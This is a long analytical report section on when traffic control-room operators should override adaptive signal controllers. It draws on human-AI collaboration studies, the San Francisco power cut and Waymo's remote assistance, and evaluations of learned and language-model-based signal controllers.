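Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The AI systems tested are now outdated. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. An operator who knows about a closure is more accurate than the automated control for that street, but probably less accurate for the rest of the network.

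*Man and machine* (2026), a newer review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies confirming that overrides are common, but it is harder to establish whether they help. The review also describes a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's.

A low override rate does not show that people would have reached the same decision alone. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. A control room that records few overrides may therefore have an excellent automated controller, or operators who accept whatever it does.

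### How the settings compare

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Setting | Possible private information | Feedback | Time pressure | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts | Suppliers' knowledge of new products | Slow, as stock turns over about once a year | Low | Fairly easy |
| Fashion prices | Trends missing from the data | Sales within days, unsold stock much later | Moderate, with weekly changes | Possible for future sales only |
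| Bail | Health and personal circumstances | Slow, and absent for people in jail | High | Impossible for time already spent in jail |
| Chest X-rays | Clinical history | Often incomplete | Moderate, about three minutes a case | Depends on the treatment |
| Child welfare | The call and correct records | Mainly from cases that workers investigate | Moderate | Possible, but a child may already have come to harm |
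| Burst main | The street is closed | Minutes, with a camera | High | Easy, apart from delay already caused |

An operator dealing with the burst main has unusually good conditions for an override. The information that only the operator has is decisive, a camera can confirm it, and restoring the old split takes a few minutes. The main disadvantage is time pressure, since the northbound street could fill in four minutes.

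An operator who overrides the signals at a burst main gets feedback quickly but never sees how the queue would have behaved under the controller alone. A buyer who keeps a slow-selling part in stock can measure the result easily but has to wait a year for it.

### What carries over to traffic signals

The 90 per cent figure from the bail study is a poor estimate of how often signal operators are wrong, because judges had to predict what a person would do months later, while an operator often needs to find out whether a street is closed now. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar distinction between diagnosis, where people can in principle learn the truth, and prediction, where some uncertainty always remains.

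An operator responding to a closure also has to predict how long the repair will take and how many drivers will divert, and the bail results are a reason to be modest about both predictions. At the burst main, the cap works over a wide range of diversion rates because eastbound traffic cannot use the green anyway. A plan that sends drivers through six other junctions depends much more on those predictions.

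The retail results support rules based on the kind of override. Car-parts buyers did well with new products and badly with old ones, even though the same people made both kinds of decision. A city could let operators act freely on confirmed closures and ask for more evidence before they change the signal splits at a junction that is working normally. Such a rule needs less data than rating individuals, which was difficult even with 110 overrides for each judge.

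The size of these gains cannot be used to estimate gains in traffic control. A 23 per cent rise in profit on new car parts, for example, cannot be converted into the vehicle-hours a cap would save. An override at one signal also affects neighbouring signals more directly than a bail decision affects the next defendant. Zalando's researchers handled a milder version of this problem by randomising groups of similar products. A traffic agency would have to randomise groups of linked junctions or whole periods of the day.

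Both retail trials recorded the changes people wanted to make and then carried out only some of them. A control room could do the same with routine adjustments. Operators would enter each change they wanted to make, and software would apply half of them at random and leave the controller alone for the rest. If the standard deviation of delay equals its mean, the formula used earlier for incidents shows that detecting a 25 per cent reduction in delay would take 512 adjustments, or about a year at ten a week.

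Such a trial should exclude confirmed closures, because withholding an override would mean knowingly giving green time to a blocked street. The agency would still have to use simulation to estimate the value of overrides during closures, but the trial would show whether operators' other interventions were worth their time.

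## Why operators override too little, too late or too often

Managers can use a control room's records to see which mistake its operators tend to make. At the burst main, an early override that someone soon checks is worthwhile if the chance of a real closure exceeds 20 per cent, so even operators who judge the risk well will sometimes act on false reports. Operators are probably waiting for too much proof if every such override in a year was for a real closure, and are intervening too readily if only one in ten was. Managers need to know which mistake is more common before they choose a remedy, because a rule that discourages careless overrides will also delay some good ones.

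### How better software can reduce attention

Automation bias can look like trust or like inattention. An operator may see on camera that the eastbound queue is not moving but assume there is a good reason for the controller's long green. Or the operator may not look at the camera at all, because the controller is nearly always right.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models inattention as a reasonable choice. A worker can accept the software's recommendation or pay a cost to find out the truth. The worker checks whenever the chance of an error exceeds that cost, with the value of a correct decision set at 1. If outcomes A and B are equally likely beforehand and the software gives a score s between 0 and 1, then

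probability of A = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

where a is the software's precision. At a = 1 the score carries no information and the probability is always 50 per cent. Higher values of a push the probability towards 0 or 1, so fewer cases look doubtful enough to check. With a checking cost of 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Precision (a) | Errors by the software alone | Cases the worker checks | Errors by worker and software together |
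|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |

Raising the precision from 2 to 3 halves the software's own errors, but joint errors rise by more than half because the worker checks far fewer cases. The worker is still better off, because the effort saved outweighs the harm to them from the extra errors. The city is worse off if each error harms it more than about seven times as much as it harms the worker. That is plausible in a control room, where an operator who misses a closure is not delayed by it.

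Dell’Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each chose which of 44 job applicants to interview based on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that measured mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters were randomly assigned either no help or recommendations that were about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or almost always correct, and the recruiters knew how accurate their recommendations were. The table shows the results for the last 32 applications, after a practice period, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

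| Accuracy of the software | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 20 s | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 s | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 s | 74% | 74% |
| Almost perfect | 19 s | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker software spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better version, a clear difference. The evidence that they also made better decisions is thin. Chance could easily explain the one-percentage-point gap in correct decisions, and a finer measure that included the recruiters' confidence gave only a borderline result.

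The figures also suggest that people can override good software too often. Recruiters with the 85 per cent version rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, though they would have scored about 85 per cent by accepting them all. Only about three in ten of their overrides can have been right, compared with about half among recruiters with the weaker software, so inattention evidently made overrides worse as well as less frequent.

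Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations might deliberately use less accurate software to keep people alert. This would work badly for traffic signals, because the controller sets thousands of greens an hour, far more than anyone could check. A city would do better to direct operators' attention to the few junctions where the controller's assumptions look doubtful. Dell'Acqua also mentions stronger incentives and more engaging tasks, but the experiment did not test them.

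Some people may follow software against their own judgement because they think their employer expects it. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose this social pressure as a separate cause of overreliance, and they ran four studies with a design borrowed from research on conformity. If they are right, clearer screens will not be enough, and operators will also need to know that they may cap a phase without asking permission and that nobody will blame them for a sensible override that proves unnecessary.

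### Lost practice and lost awareness

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the hardest cases, to the operator. Automation also removes the routine work that kept operators in practice. When it fails, operators whose skills have weakened have to deal with a situation that the designers could not handle.

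That person also needs to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran industrial processes by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. At the burst main, they would have to find out how much green time the eastbound street was getting, whether SCOOT had already started moving that green time north, and how full the neighbouring streets were. If this took 10 minutes, an override that could have started after 10 minutes would start after 20 and save 11 vehicle-hours instead of 44.

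Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that as software took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work to do while it functioned normally. When it failed, they performed worse than people who had had less help, and they tended to be less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely when the software chose actions as well as analysing information. Adaptive signal control goes further, since it chooses the signal timings and also carries them out.

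Jamieson and Skraaning later challenged this conclusion, having found no such trade-off among professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear plant. They argued that simpler laboratory tasks were a poor guide to complex work. Members of Onnasch's team replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Like a nuclear plant, a traffic control room has trained staff and written procedures, but its operators also supervise hundreds of junctions with little time for each. It is therefore uncertain how much awareness they lose.

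Operators have reason to practice manual control whichever side of this dispute is right. Bainbridge suggested that they take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The Charlottesville results for hand control were clearest in the later attempts, which suggests that even a little practice can help.

Practice on a real but quiet junction would add little delay. Suppose delay there is normally 10 vehicle-hours per hour, and an operator runs the junction by hand for 15 minutes a week. If delay rises by 15 per cent then, roughly what Transport for London's figure implies for losing SCOOT, the practice adds about 0.4 vehicle-hours a week, or 20 a year. The early override at the burst main saves more than twice that in half an hour.

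### Distrust after visible mistakes

People also reject software that performs better than they do. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen that its mistakes were smaller than a human forecaster's. An adaptive controller easily attracts this distrust because anybody can see a green light on an empty street, while the few seconds it saved drivers at each of a hundred other junctions are invisible.

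Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output. In the first study, 288 participants estimated how 20 real students had ranked on a mathematics test, and earned more for accurate estimates. They knew that a statistical model's estimates were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. Of those who had to accept all the model's estimates unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each estimate by up to 10 points and 73 per cent of those who could replace 10 of the 20.

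Both of these groups made more accurate estimates than the first, largely because more of them used the model. Participants who could move estimates by up to 10 points moved them by less than 5 on average. In later studies, even a severe limit on adjustments did not make people less willing to use the model, and limited adjustment gave better long-term results than unlimited adjustment.

A control room could apply this by letting operators change green times at any junction by a few seconds without approval, which would do little harm and might keep them willing to leave the controller running. Confirmed closures would need an exemption, because a few seconds would not be enough at the burst main, where the operator has to cut the eastbound green from 55 seconds to 15.

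Operators who seem to distrust automated advice may have other reasons for not following it. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes trials in Chicago of software that recommended how long to hold buses to keep the gaps between them even. On one route, supervisors at the stops passed on 174 instructions, and drivers followed about 57 per cent of them. Drivers who did not comply tended to have more years of service.

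On a second route, drivers complied less when the recommended departure was further from the timetable. The transit agency had told them it would not enforce punctuality during the trial, but some thought leaving late would cut into their break. At some stops on the first route, a driver who waited as instructed could also miss the green at the next signal. Training drivers to trust the algorithm would not remove either reason for not complying.

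The first route's passengers still waited 5.7 per cent less on average than before the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which holding buses achieved 88 per cent of its maximum benefit when drivers ignored half the instructions at random, but substantially less when the same vehicles always ignored them. An agency should therefore look at which drivers override instructions, as well as how often.

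Partial compliance is more dangerous when recommendations depend on each other. London Business School describes a model in which advice that doesn't allow for partial compliance can produce worse results than no advice. Suppose software recommends a longer northbound green and a sign that would send 400 more vehicles an hour onto the northbound street. If the operator accepts the sign but leaves the green at 37 seconds, demand rises from 600 to 1,000 vehicles an hour while capacity stays at 740. Software should offer such a pair as a single choice.

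### Giving one's own view the same weight every time

An operator who trusts the controller moderately may compromise with it. In numbers, a compromise is a weighted average:

final setting = w × own preference + (1 − w) × algorithm's setting

This becomes a mistake when w stays the same whether or not the person has private information. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, co-authored by Jordan Tong, calls this habit naive advice weighting.

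At the burst main, the controller sets 55 seconds of eastbound green and the operator wants 15. With w at one half, the green is set to 35 seconds. Northbound traffic then gets 45 seconds, enough for 900 vehicles an hour when 1,000 arrive, so the queue keeps growing because the operator has given too little weight to a fact. On a normal morning, the controller's 43 seconds are about right, but the operator has a hunch that 33 would be better. The same w is too high for a hunch, because it cuts the green to 38 seconds and raises the eastbound degree of saturation from 81 to 92 per cent, high enough to risk serious congestion.

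Participants in the study's first experiment forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's, using a constant weight, which increased their forecasting error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used helped them see when to depart from it and cut the error by 25 per cent. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to use only their private information when deciding how far to deviate, which cut the error by 34 per cent.

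Forecasting sales is very different from retiming a signal while a queue grows, so these percentages will not apply to signal control. The method is still promising for control rooms. For each approach to a junction, a screen could show the saturation flow the controller assumes, which detectors it is using and how many departures it predicts per cycle. At the burst main, the screen would show about 21 predicted departures per cycle and none counted. The operator would then change only the settings the closure affects and leave the rest to the algorithm.

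Such a display would also help an operator who has just arrived at the screen, because it gathers the facts needed to understand what the controller is doing. It should be short, because operators would struggle to find the one wrong figure if they had a page of parameters for each of 380 junctions.

### Overriding and never finding out

A person who overrides often may never discover that the machine was right. *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) summarises a mathematical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of the business school ESMT Berlin. In the model, a person supervises a machine that advises, for example, whether a patient needs a biopsy. Doing the biopsy shows whether the machine was right to advise it. If the person decides against it, there may be no result, and the person's opinion of the machine stays the same.

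Suppose an operator remembers ten routine disagreements with the controller, and the controller was right in four of them. Its true success rate in such cases is 80 per cent, but the operator believes it is 40 per cent and overrides every time. After a thousand more disagreements the operator still believes this, because none of them has shown what the controller would have achieved. If the operator lets the controller act in the next 20 cases and it is right in 16, its record becomes 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent, which might be enough to change the operator's habit.

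Operators can learn in this biased way without disliking machines. An operator who began with a short run of bad luck could override for years in good faith. Experience with traffic signals can even mislead operators, since queues often shrink by themselves and an operator who has just intervened will naturally assume the intervention worked.

The obvious remedy is for operators to let the controller run in some of the routine cases where they would rather intervene, as they would in a randomised trial of adjustments. De Véricourt and Gurkan's results are theoretical, so they show how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

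### The San Francisco power cut

Even a skilled and attentive operator will respond too late if too many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment.

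A regulatory filing by Waymo (2026) gives the company's timeline. Waymo detected the first dark signals around noon and reports that its cars had no notable trouble crossing them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

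The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one lasting 53 minutes, and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

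The two accounts differ a little on when the trouble began. Soon after 2:20 p.m., firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic near the burning substation, and the dispatchers' calls began at around three. This may still fit Waymo's statement that its cars were handling dark signals at that time, since a car can obstruct a fire engine for other reasons. SFMTA also cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

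Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Such a system can fall behind quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. If ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can handle 1,200 an hour. They have time to spare if 800 cars each ask once an hour. If each car asks twice an hour, 1,600 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 400 an hour. After one hour, a new request has to wait 20 minutes. The real numbers are not public. Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority.

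In this example, 14 workers could keep up with the doubled demand, but a larger surge would overwhelm them too. Reducing the number of requests is more robust. The power was out across the area, yet remote workers were confirming the consequences one car at a time. Waymo has since created a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which informs every car at once. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond before a long backlog forms.

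These changes would not solve every problem. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Someone who handles each request separately has no reason to choose that order. A senior fire officer also explained in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. Waymo counted 62 cars that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that emergency crews moved.

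Waymo can also reduce demand by taking cars off the road. It suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on 18 November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026) and paused rides again five days later because a storm was forecast (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A traffic agency can't take its junctions out of service when a storm approaches, but it can put extra operators on call, prepare one command for a whole district and decide in advance which closures come first.

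The order in which an operator handles closures can matter a good deal. Suppose two closures each need ten minutes of work. Dealing with the burst main would save 44 vehicle-hours if done first and 11 if done second, while dealing with a closure on a quiet street would save 5 either way. Starting with the burst main therefore saves 49 vehicle-hours, and starting with the quiet street saves 16. An operator who answers alarms in the order they arrive could easily lose most of the benefit.

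### Reasons, feedback and drills

Control rooms can require operators to give a reason for each override. The most useful question is what information the operator has that the controller lacks, because the answer distinguishes a specific fact, such as a street closure, from a general feeling that the timings are wrong. The experiment in which people were asked to rely only on private information gives some indirect support for this approach. The operator should answer after changing the signals, because spending thirty seconds on a form first would add about four vehicles to the northbound queue, and an awkward form might discourage a hesitant operator from overriding.

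Feedback on past overrides should include cases where nobody intervened. If operators see only their own false alarms, they will become more hesitant to override, even if they already wait too long. A monthly summary could list overrides for real closures, overrides for streets that were open, and closures that operators missed or reached late. An engineer could also simulate larger incidents with and without the override. Supervisors in the Chicago bus trials logged their instructions on a phone as they worked, which shows that this record-keeping is feasible.

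After the power cut, San Francisco asked state regulators to require emergency plans and tabletop exercises from driverless-car companies, as well as road exercises on request. These drills can reveal practical faults, such as a hotline that nobody answers, before those faults delay an ambulance. They prepare operators less reliably for surprises. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so operators should practise working out which of the controller's assumptions is wrong, as well as carrying out a plan for a burst main.

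Drills also need a realistic share of false alarms. In the earlier example of a city with 500 junctions, only 8 of 152 daily alarms were true. If every alarm in a drill is true, operators may learn to act without checking. Supervisors could instead add a few test alarms to ordinary shifts and stop each test before anyone changes a signal. Eight tests a day would take 24 minutes to check and would double the number of alarms that call for a response. That would give operators more reason to keep checking, but too many tests would leave them less time for real closures.

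## Software that takes over part of the operator's work

Operators miss closures partly because they have too much to watch, so research teams and suppliers are trying to give some of the work to software. Dealing with the burst main means noticing that something is wrong, working out that a street is closed, choosing a response and putting it into effect. Most systems do only some of these tasks and leave the rest to a person or other software.

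| Software | Tasks it takes over | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident detection program | Noticing | Someone to check the alarm |
| Language model that adjusts a controller | Interpreting | A description of the incident |
| Plan-recommendation software | Choosing | A confirmed incident, and often its expected duration |
| Predictive controller trained on incidents | Interpreting, choosing and acting | The location and the blocked lanes |

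Some products only make a task easier. SCATS has a new interface, SCATS Console, with a live map of the whole network that helps operators notice congestion and incidents. Operators still have to work out what has happened and decide what to do.

### Planning with a learned model of traffic

GNN-MPC, the controller that Nguyen and colleagues developed, is a form of model predictive control. A conventional version predicts each queue with a formula such as

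next queue = current queue + arrivals − the smaller of (current queue) and (saturation flow × green time)

On a closed street, this formula subtracts departures that never happen. GNN-MPC replaces it with two graph neural networks, learned models that pass information between connected points. One network predicts traffic at each junction, accounting for the signals at neighbouring junctions. The other uses that forecast to predict the queue and waiting time in each lane. The team trained both on simulated traffic with random incidents, so they could learn how a blocked lane affects queues without an engineer calculating a new saturation flow.

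The software chooses a phase for every junction every 10 seconds. With three phases at each of 21 junctions, there are about 10³⁰ possible plans for three such steps, far too many to test. GNN-MPC therefore starts from a simple plan and improves it one junction at a time, holding the others fixed. It keeps a change only if it improves the predicted outcome for the whole network.

The main test used a simulated network of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, with two incidents in each scenario. Almost all the lanes at its stop lines are short turning lanes, half of them under 24 metres long, so detectors covering only those lanes miss most of a long queue. Nguyen and colleagues added measurements up to 300 metres upstream and compared controllers with and without the extra measurements.

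| Controller | Average travel time | Trips completed, out of 4,240 | Vehicles that never entered the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 333 s | 3,808 | 27 |
| Max-pressure | 310 s | 3,753 | 193 |
| Max-pressure with upstream measurement | 268 s | 3,840 | 15 |
| GNN-MPC without upstream measurement | 306 s | 3,794 | 174 |
| GNN-MPC | 233 s | 3,958 | 12 |

GNN-MPC cut travel time by 13 per cent compared with max-pressure control that had the same upstream measurement. Adding that measurement to ordinary max-pressure control closed more than half of its gap with GNN-MPC. Without the measurement, GNN-MPC did about as well as ordinary max-pressure control. A city with short turning lanes might therefore benefit a lot from better detectors before it buys a better controller.

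The learned model also matters, at least in Ingolstadt. Travel time there rose by 31 to 34 per cent when the team replaced only that model with either of two calibrated conventional ones. On a simulated grid of 16 junctions with long lanes, the same change added only 3.3 seconds. The conventional models had particular trouble predicting how a choice of phase would affect vehicles waiting upstream of the short lanes, a problem that exists with or without an incident. The team did no incident-free runs in Ingolstadt, so the results cannot separate the effect of incidents from that of heavy traffic.

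### What the controller must be told

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the controller receives the location and number of blocked lanes as soon as an incident starts, and is notified as soon as it ends. An unannounced closure violates this assumption. Even the early override at the burst main came ten minutes after the street closed, and by then GNN-MPC would have made 60 decisions.

The assumption mattered less than one might expect. Withholding the incident details added 2.1 seconds to the average journey on the grid, mostly in the scenario with a full closure. In Ingolstadt it had no clear effect, although the margin of error was about 8 seconds either way. The controller's inputs include recent queue lengths, so it may have been responding to lanes that failed to empty.

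However, these incidents were probably easier to handle than the burst main. The experiments ran in a simulator called T-REX. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes T-REX as placing random incidents anywhere along a street except within 10 metres of either end. If the later study kept this rule, only about 8 per cent of blockages on a 280-metre street would be within 30 metres of the stop line, where a closure misleads controllers most.

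GNN-MPC is also some way from use on real streets. On the grid, planning took an average of 9.9 of the 10 seconds available, even in the faster of two computing modes, but the simulation treated every plan as ready instantly. The planner also set no minimum green time, so a 10-second step with 3 seconds of yellow can leave only 7 seconds of green, while pedestrians at the example junction need 15. Enforcing a 15-second minimum would probably reduce the gains.

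### Controllers that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning controller tries signal changes in simulation and gradually favours those that reduce delay. It learns which phase to choose for each set of readings, without explicitly predicting traffic. Such controllers can do very well in conditions like those they were trained in. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), one cut average delay at a simulated junction by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the traffic movement, compared with optimised vehicle-actuated control. After training on varied demand, it also coped with traffic patterns it had not encountered.

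Incidents are harder because they change how traffic responds to a green light as well as how much traffic arrives. The 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues compared several reinforcement-learning methods and found that none was best in all conditions. Simpler methods learned quickly but performed much worse during incidents. Methods with a coordinating layer above the individual junctions tended to be steadier on large, irregular networks but took longer to train.

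The GNN-MPC experiments show how large the deterioration can be. These are average travel times on the grid for two conventional methods and three of the five reinforcement-learning controllers.

| Controller | Four milder scenarios | Scenario with a full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 293 s | 349 s |
| Max-pressure | 165 s | 282 s |
| IDQN (each junction learns separately) | 169 s | 573 s |
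| MPLight (learns from pressure) | 162 s | 233 s |
| FMA2C (has a coordinating layer) | 216 s | 277 s |

IDQN beat max-pressure control in three of the four milder scenarios. But with a full closure, the average journey under IDQN took more than nine minutes, much longer than under fixed timings. A city that tested IDQN only on ordinary days and minor incidents could easily have bought it without discovering this problem. The team trained only one copy of each controller, so another copy of IDQN might have done better or worse.

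In the 2025 study, adding incidents to the training did not help unless the controller also received information about the incident. In the later experiments, four of the five controllers did better on the grid after training without incidents, but four of the five did better in Ingolstadt after training with them. One likely reason that training with incidents does not always help is that a closed street and a busy one can produce the same readings. A controller that cannot distinguish them learns the response that works best on average, which will usually be the one for a busy street.

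### A language model as traffic police

Wei and colleagues' "virtual traffic police" leaves the adaptive controller in place and uses a language model to correct its figures. The model receives the time, place and type of an incident, a description of the junction, and similar cases from a small library of past incidents. It then identifies the affected lanes and sets a saturation flow for each. The controller still chooses the phases, so a slow answer from the language model does not hold up the signals.

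Under max-pressure control, the correct weight for fully blocked lanes is zero. In one example with a single closed lane, the language model assigned a weight of zero when it had past cases to consult. Without them, it assigned 0.5, or 0.7 when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

A weight of 0.5 can leave the signal's decision unchanged. Suppose 30 vehicles are stuck eastbound at the burst main, 12 are waiting northbound and both exits are clear. Half of 30 is 15, so the eastbound street still gets the green. The weight would have to fall below 0.4 to change the decision, and lower still as the stationary queue grew, so only a weight of zero works for any queue length.

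The table shows average delay at the junction with heavy demand.

| Incident and controller | Controller alone | Language model without past cases | Language model with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blockage, max-pressure | 305.5 s | 262.8 s | 232.3 s |
| Full blockage, model predictive | 215.9 s | 190.2 s | 185.3 s |
| Roadworks, max-pressure | 140.2 s | 139.2–139.4 s | 134.7 s |
| Roadworks, model predictive | 135.9 s | 126.6–136.9 s | 121.6 s |

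In the full blockage, even a partial correction achieved more than half of the possible saving. The gains were much smaller during roadworks, which closed only some of the lanes. With moderate demand, one language model raised delay under model predictive control from 54.8 to 59.8 seconds when it worked without past cases, but reduced it to 49.5 seconds when it had them.

The library contained only six cases, three crashes and three sets of roadworks. The test incidents were of the same two types but differed in layout, lanes and wording. Wei and colleagues also tested two types that were not in the library. In one, elderly pedestrians needed longer to cross. With one language model and max-pressure control, 84 per cent of them finished crossing during the green on the system's first attempt, and 99 per cent on its second, after it had added the first attempt to its library. This improvement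 is useful for recurring incidents, but less so for a burst main that a city meets once in several years, when the outcome depends on the first attempt.

Before storing a new case, the system uses a language model to check the reasoning behind it. This check doesn't consider how traffic responded, so a plausible mistake could pass, enter the library, and lead to wrong answers later.

All these results come from one simulated junction. The language models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, so their errors are weak evidence of what current models would do. A more capable model would probably set a blocked lane to zero without help. It would still need an accurate description, which the models in these experiments were given. Wei and colleagues suggest that cameras with image-reading software, or reports from drivers, could provide one in practice.

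An inaccurate description could be worse than none. If a caller confuses the two streets, the language model might set the northbound weight to zero. Eastbound traffic would then keep its 55 seconds of green, and the northbound queue would grow by 500 vehicles an hour. With a weight of zero, the northbound street would not regain any green time, however long its queue became. A simple check would catch this error. If the language model marks a street as closed while the loop beyond the junction is counting a dozen vehicles a cycle from it, the software should reject the correction and alert the operator.

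### Recommending a response

Once an operator has confirmed an incident, software can help choose a response. *Traffic signal control optimization under severe incident conditions using Genetic Algorithm* (Mao, Mihăiță and Cai, 2019) describes a search for the best green times after a severe incident. A single junction with four phases, each lasting from 3 to 90 seconds, has almost 60 million possible plans. A genetic algorithm tests a random selection of these in simulation, combines the better ones, makes small random changes and repeats the process.

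The new timings cut total travel time in a simulated network by about 41 per cent compared with timings that the same method had optimised for normal traffic and that stayed in place during the incident. An adaptive controller might already have achieved part of that gain. Mao and colleagues also assumed that somebody had detected and verified the incident and predicted how long it would last. They counted yellow time as green and ignored the time lost between phases, which makes every plan look somewhat better than it would be on the street.

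Cercola, Gatti and colleagues built software that recommends sequences of actions to motorway operators in Italy, such as calling the police and then closing a lane (*Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway*, 2025). They compared two designs. In the first, a language model converts the operator's description to a standard form, and a conventional optimisation program chooses the actions from thousands of past reports. In the second, a language model chooses the actions using past cases and the company's 600-page manual.

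The optimisation program gives each action a cost:

cost = time the action takes + penalty / number of times operators have taken it

The program adds a penalty to each action's time, equal to the average time an action requires divided by the number of reports in which that action appears. If the average is 6 minutes, an action that takes 10 minutes and appears in 12 reports scores 10.5. One that took 5 minutes the only time it was tried scores 11, so the program selects the more familiar action. This sensibly guards against copying a lucky accident, but it also counts against unusual responses, which a rare closure may need.

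Cercola and colleagues tested both designs on past events. The advice from the design with the optimisation program changed less when they altered details that should not have affected the response. The language model that made its own decisions was GPT-4o mini, also from 2024, so current models may be more consistent.

The study scored recommendations by how closely they matched the manual, and did not measure any effect on traffic. Both designs scored lower on breakdowns because they often recommended doing nothing, whereas the manual lists several actions. Some drivers restart their cars and leave before anyone needs to help, so some of the recommendations that lowered the score may have been good advice. Software that learns from past reports can also copy operators' bad habits, such as waiting too long before diverting traffic.

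### Approval before a plan starts, or a chance to stop it

A control room that receives a recommended plan can require an operator's approval, or let the plan start automatically unless an operator stops it. San Diego's corridor system could work either way. Requiring approval delays good plans, but without that step a plan may run without anyone checking it.

The burst main can show when each is better. Let p be the probability that the closure is real and a the chance that an operator checks the plan within 3 minutes. If nobody checks by then, assume that nobody looks for half an hour. As before, the cap saves 44 vehicle-hours if it starts at once and 32 if it starts 3 minutes later, and the transition costs 3. A mistaken cap costs another 1 vehicle-hour if an operator cancels it after 3 minutes and 100 if it runs unchecked. The expected savings are:

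approval needed: 29 × a × p

runs unless stopped: 41p − (1 − p) × (3 + a + 100 × (1 − a))

The table shows how likely the closure has to be before starting the plan automatically is better. The last column adds a timer that cancels an unchecked plan after 10 minutes. The timer reduces the harm from an unchecked mistake from 100 vehicle-hours to 11, and keeps 33 of the 44 vehicle-hours saved if the closure is real.

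| Chance that an operator checks in time | Threshold without a timer | Threshold with a 10-minute timer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Without a timer, software should require the strongest evidence before starting a plan automatically when operators are overloaded, because nobody is free to catch its mistakes. With a timer, the operators' workload has much less effect on how much evidence is needed. In every row of the table, the software should wait for approval after a lone detector alarm (5 per cent likely to be true), but an alarm with a matching navigation-app report (74 per cent) justifies an automatic start.

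These figures assume that an operator who checks a plan always judges it correctly. If the operator approves every prompt without looking, good plans start 3 minutes late and bad ones still go ahead. The figures also cover only a single cap that is easy to undo. Requiring approval is more reasonable for a plan that sends thousands of drivers through a residential area, because a mistake would do more harm and drivers who have already left the main road cannot go back.

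### Learning to defer

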